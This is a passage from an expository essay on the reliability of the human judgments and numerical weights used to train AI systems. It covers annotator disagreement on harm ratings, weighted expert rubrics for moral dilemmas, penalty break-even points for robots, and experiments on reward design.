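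Kim and colleagues' annotators had median ratings ranging from 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, yet they ranked twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. As with the Texans' group averages, averaging over the ten or more requests in each category hides disagreement about individual requests. Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, but this effect can hardly be large if the rankings were nearly the same. Pairs of annotators disagreed in 27 per cent of cases about whether a particular answer was harmful. They agreed well about physical danger, but kappa was only 0.09 for answers that pitied or glorified disabled people.

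The psychiatrists agreed little, even though they had trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average severity rating would need eighteen such psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where the stakes were highest. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about attention deficit disorder. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

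The figures for harm may also be low because nearly all the answers looked harmless, which would lower the ICC on its own. In the description of the scales, 5 is always the best score, and the strictest psychiatrist gave an average of 4.73 for severity. Elsewhere, however, Jafari and colleagues treat a high score as more harm, which would mean that this psychiatrist found almost every answer from GPT-5 and three other models extremely dangerous.

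### Mistakes, wavering and differences of values

Developers should train annotators better or average their answers if the annotators disagree because they are careless, but an average may represent nobody if they disagree because they have different values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference labels reflect diverse human values rather than errors, but concedes that the two are still hard to separate in practice.

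Some disagreement is plainly error. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people applied detailed written definitions to chatbot conversations. They disagreed about the user's intent in 43 of every 1,000 conversations for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. Three language models using the same definitions disagreed in 38 and 84, respectively. When the researchers examined cases where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, they found annotators reacting to the surface of a text, for instance by flagging death threats that had no identifiable target without working through the definition. The models' greater agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

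People also contradict themselves. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100, with an example at each end of the scale. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found three pairs of requests in this set that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

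In another dataset, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotators often have no settled preference to report. This is surely true for a greeting, and it does no harm. The reactor requests are more worrying because the annotator presumably did have a view and the wording hid it.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from Li and colleagues' data, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of the requests. The less consistent half had rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering for consistency would remove lenient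 people along with careless ones and unintentionally settle a disagreement about values.

There is also good evidence of lasting differences between raters. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict people's ratings of fifty new requests. Its predictions were off by 25 points on average when it was shown the group's average ratings for the other hundred requests, and by 20 when it was shown the person's own ratings. People's ratings therefore follow personal patterns that carry over to new cases, though some of the improvement may come only from learning who gives high numbers.

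Those patterns have little to do with the traits that surveys usually record. Li and colleagues found that age, education, politics, moral outlook and similar traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9 per cent when they included interactions between the traits. A demographically balanced panel would therefore not guarantee a balance of views about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits also predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so they do not identify careless annotators either.

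Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists about the reasons for their ratings. The psychiatrists agreed least about whether an answer respected the limits of what a chatbot should do (ICC 0.09). One gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 on this scale and explained that a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Another required only that the answer suggest professional help and not be presented as therapy.

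Jafari and colleagues call the psychiatrists' disagreement an irreducible conflict of values, but it looks more like two disagreements. The psychiatrists applied different rules to the same words, and they also disagreed about which rule is better for patients. A sentence in the instructions could have made them apply the same rule and produce matching scores, but they would still have disagreed about which rule is better. A high agreement coefficient would have shown only that someone else had chosen the rule for them.

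Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, offer a way to distinguish people who use a scale oddly from people who see harm differently. They start with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. These labels can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. For each score a person uses, they calculate what share of the items given that score are unsafe according to the reference. If the share rises with the score, the person's ratings track severity, even if the person never gives a score above 2. They also check how well the person's scores separate unsafe items from safe ones.

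However, the reference is itself somebody's view of harm. A rater with a considered minority view and a rater who clicks at random can both score low, and researchers have to show each rater the same items again to tell them apart.

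## Expert rubrics with numerical weights

Annotators seldom choose the numbers that train a chatbot, but rubric writers do when they give each criterion a positive or negative weight. A judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weights of those criteria determine the answer's score. Developers use these scores to test models and, increasingly, to reward them during training. Writing weighted rubrics is the closest current practice to what Ana, Ben and Carol did when they assigned numbers to a lie, a vase and an injury, although most rubric weights apply to what an answer contains rather than to what happens in the world.

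### How one weight decides between two answers

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his hospitalized mother that her dog has died. An expert writes four criteria, and two answers meet some of them.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs honesty against the mother's distress | +3 | meets | meets |
| Suggests a practical next step | +2 | meets | |
| Suggests asking the nurses for advice | +1 | meets | meets |
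| Recommends inventing a story about the dog | −1 | meets | |

X gets 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 5 points and Y gets 3 + 1 = 4, so training on this rubric pushes the chatbot towards X. If the expert had written −2 for the invented story, the two answers would tie at 4, and with −3, X would get 3 points and Y would still get 4.

The two expert projects in this section convert such totals into scores in different ways. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a set of questions about law and finance, follow the rule of the medical test HealthBench:

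score = total weight of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

With −1 for the story, X scores 0.83 and Y scores 0.67. With −3, X drops to 0.50. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, a set of moral dilemmas, also give credit for avoiding what the negative criteria describe:

score = (positive weights met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / sum of the sizes of all weights

X now scores 0.86 and Y 0.71 in the first case, and 0.67 and 0.78 in the second. (The printed formula would give scores from −1 to 1, but its accompanying explanation and the published scores fit the version used here.) For any one rubric, the two rules differ only in unit and zero point, so they always rank answers to the same question in the same order. But the unit and zero point vary between questions, so the chatbot with the better average under one rule can have the worse average under the other.

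### Weights from moral philosophers

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −3 to +3.

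Each weight is defined in words. A criterion gets +3 if an answer would be fundamentally flawed without it, +1 if it is only nice to have, and −3 if it describes an error that makes an answer harmful, deeply unethical or invalid. The experts were therefore sorting criteria into ordered categories. The people who designed the scale decided that a +3 criterion counts three times as much as a +1 criterion, just as someone who writes a formula for converting jurors' ratings into dollars decides how many dollars each rating becomes.

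One published rubric covers a case in which the leader of a Himalayan expedition has to choose between pushing on for medical research and turning back because a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has eighteen positive criteria, worth 45 points in all, and two negative ones at −3 each. One of the negative criteria is a recommendation to leave Alex behind with a colleague. An answer that met all eighteen positive criteria but recommended leaving Alex behind would get 48 points out of 51, or 94 per cent.

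That may be acceptable in *MoReBench*, which tests how thoroughly a model reasons, but it would be a bad reward for an agent leading the expedition. The largest penalty on the scale is −3, so no expert could record the view that abandoning a sick climber is a hundred times worse than forgetting to mention the research grant.

The weight of a moral consideration also depends on how many criteria the author divides it into. Three of the eighteen positive criteria in the Himalayan rubric concern lost funding or damaged reputations, and each is worth +2. Another author might have written a single +2 criterion about careers, which would make careers count a third as much. Two experts can therefore use the same weight for every criterion and still disagree about exchange rates. Chiu and colleagues asked reviewers to look for groups of similar criteria whose combined weight was out of proportion.

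Each rubric had one author and one reviewer. The reviewer saw the author's weights and could suggest new ones, but Chiu and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a test in which two experts weighted the same criteria independently.

The paper does report a kappa of 0.75, but for a different task. Two experts read three models' answers to 100 of the dilemmas and judged whether each answer met each criterion. The reported kappa may be too high, because an appendix reports a macro-F1 of 0.75 between the experts' labels, which for yes-or-no labels corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5. Akyürek and colleagues found a kappa of 0.59 between experts doing the same task with legal and financial answers.

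A test of whether experts agree on the weights themselves would have to account for chance agreement. Nearly 79 per cent of the weights in *MoReBench* are +2 or +3. If two experts picked positive weights at random, in proportion to the published frequencies, they would choose the same weight 40 per cent of the time.

### Approving a weight and choosing one

Akyürek and colleagues had 182 legal and financial professionals write 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10. The professional writing it first chooses one of six levels, from critically detrimental to critically important, and then a number within that level's range, such as 4 to 7 for "important" or 8 to 10 for "critically important". Akyürek and colleagues say that this reduces noise in the weights, which is plausible because the levels give everyone the same rough reference points. Two lawyers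 who both call a criterion important could still give it different weights, such as 4 and 7.

Other experts then reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9 per cent of them. However, they judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, which they could do without having a view on whether it deserved 7 points or 10.

Even if the reviewers had also approved the weights, their approval would be weaker evidence of agreement than independent choice, because people approve numbers that they would not have chosen. For example, seven lawyers working alone might give a criterion the weights 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and each might consider any weight within 4 points of their own defensible. If each lawyer reviewed the other six weights, 36 of the 42 reviews (86 per cent) would end in approval, even though no two lawyers chose the same weight and the highest weight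 is two and a half times the lowest.

Seeing the author's number may also change the reviewer's mind. Students' prices for wine and keyboards moved towards digits they knew were arbitrary, and a reviewer has a much better reason to move towards a colleague's considered judgment. A reviewer who sees a 9 and thinks "about right" might have written 5 on a blank form. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with almost any amount of disagreement. To measure the disagreement, researchers would have to delete the weights from some finished rubrics and ask several other experts to fill them in. This would take little work, because the criteria, which are the slow part, are already written.

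### Philosophers and language models on the same dilemmas

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) comes closer to comparing independent authors, though one author in each pair is a language model. Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for the same dilemmas, using the instructions the philosophers had received. A judge then checked whether the model's rubric included the point behind each of the philosopher's criteria.

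On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, counted by the philosophers' weights. Rubrics by four small and much weaker models covered nearly as much, at 81.2 to 86.2 per cent. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify what matters in a moral dilemma. Coverage may also be high because many of the criteria are so general that any sensible list would cover them, such as the Himalayan rubric's criterion for giving the implications of each option. A second philosopher's rubric would help to interpret these figures, but the dataset has only one rubric per dilemma, so we can't tell whether two philosophers' rubrics would overlap more or less than a philosopher's and a model's.

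To see what the philosophers and models each left out, Zhu and Lazar took 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own and compared each philosopher's rubric with rubrics by eleven models. They counted a point as unique only if two methods agreed. One measured how similar the wording was, and the other used a language model to read both rubrics. Over the 1,100 comparisons, they found 5,748 points that only the model had made and 2,542 that only the philosopher had made, or about 5.2 and 2.3 per comparison. The counts are not adjusted for rubric length, so a model that writes more criteria has more chances to make a unique point.

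| Subject of the unique points | Philosopher only | Model only |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's view | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |

About 80 per cent of the models' surplus comes from the second and third rows. Much of this is advice on how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count it as moral content. The models and philosophers are much closer on what is at stake for the people involved. Within the categories, however, models added 185 points about deception or manipulation that the philosophers lacked, compared with 23 that only the philosophers included. Philosophers more often added effects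 on careers and on institutions.

Wording also made a large difference to scores. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same point, and tested both versions on the same answer. The answers met the model's version 89.4 per cent of the time and the philosopher's 81.4 per cent. The gap often arose because the philosopher had added a further condition. Zhu and Lazar then had a language model rewrite the 44 per cent of human criteria that seemed tied to a particular line of argument. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

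Zhu and Lazar consider the new score fairer to the models. The rewriting may also have made the criteria too easy, since two small models both passed 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria. Either way, a weight of +3 has a different effect on a criterion that nearly every answer meets than on one that separates good answers from bad ones. Comparing two experts' weights is informative only if both experts weighted the same sentence.

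The paper's main comparisons cover which points each side made, not how much weight each side gave them. The 5,181 matched pairs would be a good place to start comparing the weights, because both authors followed the same instructions for choosing weights.

### Writing the rubric again

The same author would write a different rubric if they started again from scratch. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this variation matters when a language model writes the rubric. The model reads a software project and a description of a fault, then lists what a good repair should do and gives each item a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A second model judges proposed repairs against the list.

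For 100 tasks, Gerek and colleagues had the first model write three rubrics independently, and had the second model judge the same repairs five times with one rubric. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.081 between rubrics and 0.020 between repeated judgings. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, roughly 94 per cent of the variance in a repair's score across the three rubrics came from differences between the rubrics, and about 6 per cent from the judge's inconsistency.

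The new rubrics also changed the order of the repairs. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.96 between repeated judgments of four repairs but only about 0.74 between rubrics. The three sets of rubrics were more consistent at the coarser task of distinguishing a repair that passed the project's tests from one that failed. They scored the successful repair higher 82 to 84 per cent of the time.

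The criteria and weights changed together, so we can't say how much of the variation the weights caused. One model wrote all three rubrics, so these are occasion differences, like Carol's between Monday and Thursday. Rubrics by authors with different views would presumably differ more, particularly on moral questions, where no test shows whether an answer works.

Studies that hold the rubric fixed can make scoring look much more reliable than this. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six versions of two language models grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2 per cent. But all the judges used the same rubrics, so the study didn't measure how much the scores would have changed if someone else had written the rubrics.

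Lin also tested which part of the rubric made the judges agree. On twelve of the questions, the ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, it fell to 0.628. Most of the agreement evidently came from the official answer. A moral dilemma has no official answer, so judges have to rely on a philosopher's criteria and weights, which makes it more important to know whether another philosopher would have chosen the same ones.

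None of these studies had two people independently write rubrics for the same question. The closest human evidence comes from a check that Chiu and colleagues ran on thirty of their dilemmas. They asked two groups of experts to write arguments of about 500 words at the level of a trained philosopher, with each group defending a different conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics didn't favour either conclusion. But an argument that one expert considered high-quality earned only about half the points in another expert's rubric. The word limit must explain part of this, since nobody can make more than twenty separate points well in 500 words. Some of it probably reflects different views about which points a good argument needs.

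### Whether the stated weights matter

The weight an expert gives a criterion may differ from the weight that the training program effectively applies. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score an answer by how confident they are that it meets a criterion. It defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score the judge gives to answers that actually meet the criterion minus the average score it gives to answers that don't. The criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by this gain.

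Suppose an expert gives honesty a weight of 3 and clear layout a weight of 1. The judge scores layout reliably, giving an average of 0.9 when it is clear and 0.1 when it is not, a difference of 0.8. It scores honesty less reliably, giving honest answers an average of 0.6 and dishonest ones 0.4, a difference of 0.2. Honesty then adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the reward, and clear layout adds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The chatbot's reward therefore rises more when it improves its layout, even though the expert thought honesty was three times as important.

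Gains do vary this much for one small judge, Mistral-7B, averaging 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37 even when it gave yes-or-no verdicts. The judge's raw scores put 75.3 per cent of groups of answers in exactly the right order. Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain to correct for this variation reduced that share to 70.3 per cent, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's mistakes.

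Fan and colleagues also tested whether importance weights improve the ranking of answers. They compared one dataset's official weights with equal weights, using two judges and five ways of processing the judges' scores, for a total of ten comparisons. The official weights put more groups of answers in exactly the right order in four comparisons, fewer in four, and the same number in two. The average change was about a tenth of a percentage point.

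Fan and colleagues conclude that using stated importance directly as a weight is unreliable. Their test can't really show this, because they define the right order by how many criteria each answer meets, counting every criterion equally. By that standard, equal weights are correct, and official weights can help only by happening to offset the judge's errors. The official weights do seem to have made little difference to the ranking in this dataset. If they had often changed which answer came out on top, accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it never dropped by as much as one percentage point. A better test would ask experts which of two whole answers they prefer and check whether their weights predict the choice, as Whitfill and Slocum did with labelers' payments.

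A rubric can also omit an important penalty. Each extra paragraph gives an answer another chance to meet a criterion, so padding tends to raise the score unless the rubric penalises it. The scale in *MoReBench* includes −1 for faults such as an unhelpful tangent, but only 0.74 per cent of the criteria have that weight. That is about 170 criteria across 1,000 rubrics, so most rubrics have none.

Chiu and colleagues deal with length separately, by publishing a second set of scores in which they multiply each model's original score by 1,000 and divide it by the model's average length in characters. This changes the order of the fourteen models they tested. In the scores for the reasoning that models write before answering, the smaller of two Qwen3 models falls from first place to eighth, and Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote about a third as much, rises from tenth to first. If two models have the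 same original score, the one that writes twice as much gets half the adjusted score. This choice affected the ranking far more than the official weights did in Fan and colleagues' comparisons.

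## When different numbers lead to different behaviour

Depending on the choices their robots face, two designers can write very different penalties and get the same behaviour, or write similar penalties and get different behaviour.

Suppose an office robot can save time by cutting through a crowded corridor. The shortcut earns 10 extra points but has a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone. If the penalty for an injury is *L* points, the expected penalty is 0.05 × *L*. The robot avoids the shortcut only if this is more than 10, so *L* has to be above the break-even penalty of 200.

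Three designers, Dan, Elif and Frank, set the penalty at 150, 250 and 2,000. Frank's penalty is eight times Elif's, but both their robots avoid the corridor. Dan's robot goes through the corridor, even though Dan's penalty is much closer to Elif's than Frank's is.

If a shortcut gains *g* points and causes the harm with probability *p*, then

break-even penalty = *g* / *p*

This assumes that the robot keeps its gain even when someone gets hurt. If an injury also ends the delivery, the break-even penalty is *g*(1 − *p*) / *p*, or 190 in this case. Either way, a disagreement between two designers changes the robot's choice only if the break-even penalty lies between their numbers.

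### One penalty, many situations

The robot uses the same penalty in every corridor, but the risk varies. The table shows what happens if each shortcut still gains 10 points.

| Chance of injury | Break-even penalty | Dan (150) | Elif (250) | Frank (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 5% | 200 | takes | avoids | avoids |
| 2% | 500 | takes | takes | avoids |
| 1% | 1,000 | takes | takes | avoids |
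| 0.1% | 10,000 | takes | takes | takes |

Elif and Frank disagree in practice only when the risk is between 0.5 and 4 per cent, so they would have seemed to agree if tested in the first corridor alone.

The more kinds of situation a robot meets, the more likely it is that two designers' numbers will lead to different behaviour in at least one of them. Suppose the break-even penalties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000. The gap between Elif and Frank covers 15 per cent of that scale. With ten unrelated kinds of situation, the chance that at least one has a break-even penalty in the gap is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. The gap between Dan and Elif covers only 3.7 per cent, but with fifty kinds of situation the chance is about 85 per cent. Real situations won't follow such a neat pattern, but a robot that works in a whole city will probably meet some where even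 a small disagreement changes what it does.

When designers use each other's robots, the one who cares more about the harm has more to lose. If Elif has to use Frank's robot, it will refuse some shortcuts that Elif considers worth the risk. By Elif's numbers, each refusal loses at most the 10 points that the shortcut would have gained. If Frank has to use Elif's robot, it will accept risks of nearly 4 per cent. By Frank's numbers, each of these has an expected penalty of nearly 80 points for a gain of 10.

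Using break-even points also means assuming that the robot has only two options. If it can choose how fast to move, any change in the penalty may change its behaviour a little. Suppose the cost of time is proportional to 1/speed, and the expected number of injuries is proportional to the square of the speed. The best speed is then proportional to 1/∛*L*. Frank's penalty is eight times Elif's, so Frank's robot moves half as fast as Elif's.

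Conversely, large differences in a number sometimes have almost no effect. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports on simulated people who learn to move an arm to a target. Varying the rewards for getting closer to the target over three orders of magnitude hardly changed their behaviour, as long as nothing else competed with those rewards. Once the simulation also penalised effort, the size of the penalty relative to the rewards mattered, and too large a penalty made the simulated people fail at the task.

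Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the strictest driving reward they examined, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Any car fit for the road is far safer than that, so it would score higher by driving under every reward they examined, however much the penalties differ.

But the functions are all much too lenient. The strictest one would need a crash penalty roughly 2,000 times as large to demand even that teenager's level of safety, if the other rewards stayed the same. One objection to such a large penalty is that a car that still drives badly would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car's driving improves. The penalty in use halfway through training would then be a poor guide to how bad its designer thinks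 a crash is.

### Thirty designers and four numbers

Booth and colleagues came closest to running an experiment in which many designers set rewards for the same task. They recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, including 17 doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each person had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Participants received $40 each, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

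The agent is on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink, and its aim is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The simplest correct reward function gives 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things, usually to guide the agent. Each participant tried about four reward functions. Here are three of them, with the simplest correct one for comparison.

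| Author | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Drinks when thirsty, otherwise eats |
| Participant 20 | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 | As intended, at least in easy layouts |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | As intended only if the food is near the water |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Stays at the water and keeps drinking |

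Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each participant's final numbers and compared it with the best policy for the real aim. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the participants had chosen numbers that produced the intended behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, the hardest layout, only 47 per cent had. The first twelve participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other eighteen a 4-by-4 one. In the hardest layout, 4 of the first twelve succeeded, compared with 10 of the other eighteen.

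Participant 23's numbers fail because a trip to the food stops being worthwhile when the food is too far from the water. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty most of the time, and earns about 0.5 per step. At the food it earns 1 per step and can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, so a visit gains about 5 points over staying put. But on the walk back the agent is hungry and thirsty and earns −0.05 per step instead of 0.5, so each step of distance reduces that gain by 0.55 points. The gain disappears at a distance of about nine steps, or roughly seven allowing for the risk of getting thirsty on the way there. On the small grid, the food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

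The participant evidently thought that quenching thirst was good and deserved some points. In 83 per cent of the sessions, people likewise set rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent of participants remarked that rewards add up over time. Someone who set moral rewards this way might give a robot a few points for apologising and find that it bumps into people to apologise.

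Across all the sessions, participants wrote 107 different reward functions that produced the intended behaviour in easy layouts. Some may differ only by a transformation that never affects the best policy, but others have different ratios between the four states and still fall on the same side of every break-even point that matters. If we had calculated an intraclass correlation from the 107 sets of numbers, it could have shown considerable disagreement even though the resulting behaviour in those layouts was the same.

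The agreement covers only the easy layouts, and it concerns the best possible policy, which a program may never find. Booth and colleagues trained agents on all 107 functions with four learning algorithms and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings from different algorithms were mostly unrelated, with Kendall's tau between −0.08 and 0.25. A function that gave −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for the four states led to about 232,000 steps without hunger out of a million steps of training with one algorithm, but only about 100 with another.

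The size of the numbers may be part of the reason. Participant 20 first tried −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, and ended with the much larger numbers in the table. With the same algorithm and settings, agents spent about 138,000 steps without hunger under the first set and about 1,000 under the second. The ratios between the rewards also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to size. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards may keep a program that learns in big steps from settling on a good policy in the time available. If so, multiplying every reward by a hundred could change which policy a program learns without changing which policy is best.

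The task had no moral stakes, and the researchers gave every participant the same written aim. The participants' failures therefore show how much behaviour can vary when designers agree completely about what they want. Two designers who share every moral view could likewise produce one robot that helps people and another that stands at the water. Designers who also disagree about the aim would presumably differ more, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much. Booth and colleagues did not measure how closely the participants' numbers agreed, and nobody designed rewards twice.

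### A weight large enough to rule out wrongdoing

The method mentioned earlier can prevent such differences by computing how large the weight *w* on the moral reward must be so that no gain from the task outweighs it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) calls this ethical embedding.

Their example is a simple game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw it at a passer-by, get rid of it without hitting anyone, or take it to a bin. Reaching the destination earns 20 points, and every other step loses 1. The moral reward is −10 for hitting the passer-by and +10 for using the bin. The table gives each policy's total, with later rewards counting for less.

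| Policy | Task reward | Moral reward | Best if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the passer-by | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting anyone, but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The method first finds every policy that is best for some value of *w*. It then takes the policy with the highest moral reward and the runner-up, and calculates the weight at which they tie:

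*w* = task reward given up / moral reward gained = (2.27 − 0.59) / (2.4 − 0) = 0.7

Any larger weight guarantees that the best policy uses the bin. Designers who choose weights of 0.8 and 800 will therefore get the same behaviour, while designers who choose 0.6 and 0.8 won't.

As with designers A and B, the designer's unit makes no difference. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) used moral rewards of 1 instead of 10 in a version of the same game, and the required weight rose from 0.7 to 7. In both versions, using the bin has to be worth more than 7 points in the final reward function.

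In the 2022 version, designers hardly need to judge how bad anything is. They list which actions are forbidden and which are praiseworthy, and rate the praiseworthy ones from 0 to 1. Every violation subtracts one point. This is enough because the best policy involves no violations, so it doesn't depend on how bad they are relative to each other. Designers who disagree about how much worse one violation is than another, but agree on the list, would get robots that behave equally well.

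But this works only if the agent can always avoid doing wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that at least one policy breaks no rules and is as praiseworthy as possible, and they leave moral dilemmas aside. The robot on the staircase had no such policy, because it had to choose between a bruise that was certain and a one in ten chance of a broken arm. That choice depends on how the two harms compare with each other, so changing the weight on the moral part can't settle it. The guarantee also requires a finite number of states and an agent that finds the best policy. Finding it is easy in a small game but uncertain in general, as the experiment with food and water showed.

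The guarantee also leaves no room for acceptable risks. Suppose we treat every injury as a violation, and the robot's safest shortcut gains 10 points but has a one in a million chance of injuring someone. To make the robot refuse it, the penalty has to exceed 10 / 0.000001, or 10 million points. Elif, whose penalty of 250 accepts a 2 per cent risk for the same gain, would consider this robot far too timid. Refusing ever to trade harm against work is reasonable when the harm is theft, but less reasonable when it is the small risk of injuring someone while walking down a corridor.

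When there are several moral values, designers also have to decide which comes first. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the method to a self-driving car that has to respect safety, comfort and the achievement of its own goal. The car's behaviour depends on the order of these values.

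Dargasz compares ethical embedding with an agent that has no moral rewards to weigh. A moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system, corrects this agent when it neglects a duty and can teach it which duty takes priority when two conflict. In the experiments, the judge was a program that followed fixed rules. This approach only requires designers to rank duties rather than assign them numbers, but two judges who rank the duties differently will still produce different agents.

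### Checking numbers against choices

If the designers do have to write numbers, they can check whether the numbers lead to the choices they want. The coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues introduced, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, does this by comparing a person's ranking of several prospects with the ranking that the reward function implies. It is a form of Kendall's tau:

coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

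*P* is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the earlier example, the car earned 10 for a safe trip and −50 for a crash. The reward function and the person disagreed only about whether a trip with a one in ten chance of crashing was better than staying parked. If we also rank a certain safe trip and a certain crash, there are four options and six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of the pairs. The coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

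The break-even penalty for a crash is 90 in this example. Raising the penalty from 50 to 89 does not improve the coefficient, while raising it to 91, or even to a million, gives a perfect 1. The coefficient therefore reveals a bad number only if the list includes a gamble whose break-even point lies between that number and the one the person wants. To check a penalty for injury, we would need gambles with many different risks, including very small ones, where people's answers are least reliable.

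Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on the task with food and water. Without help, the eleven practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65 per cent of the time. They did so 93 per cent of the time when they could see each function's coefficient, and a chart of the rankings raised this to 95 per cent. They also found the work easier, rating the effort at 1.96 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.19.

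These gains are large, but a participant could have achieved them by always choosing the function with the higher coefficient. The study therefore shows that the coefficient is a good guide to which function trains the better agent, but gives less evidence about whether people understood the numbers. Someone also has to rank the sample runs first. The researchers ranked them by the task's known measure of success, but most moral questions have no such measure.

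In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven other practitioners the harder job of writing numbers from scratch. The practitioners set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags, and tried to match an expert's judgments about which of two landings was better. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient.

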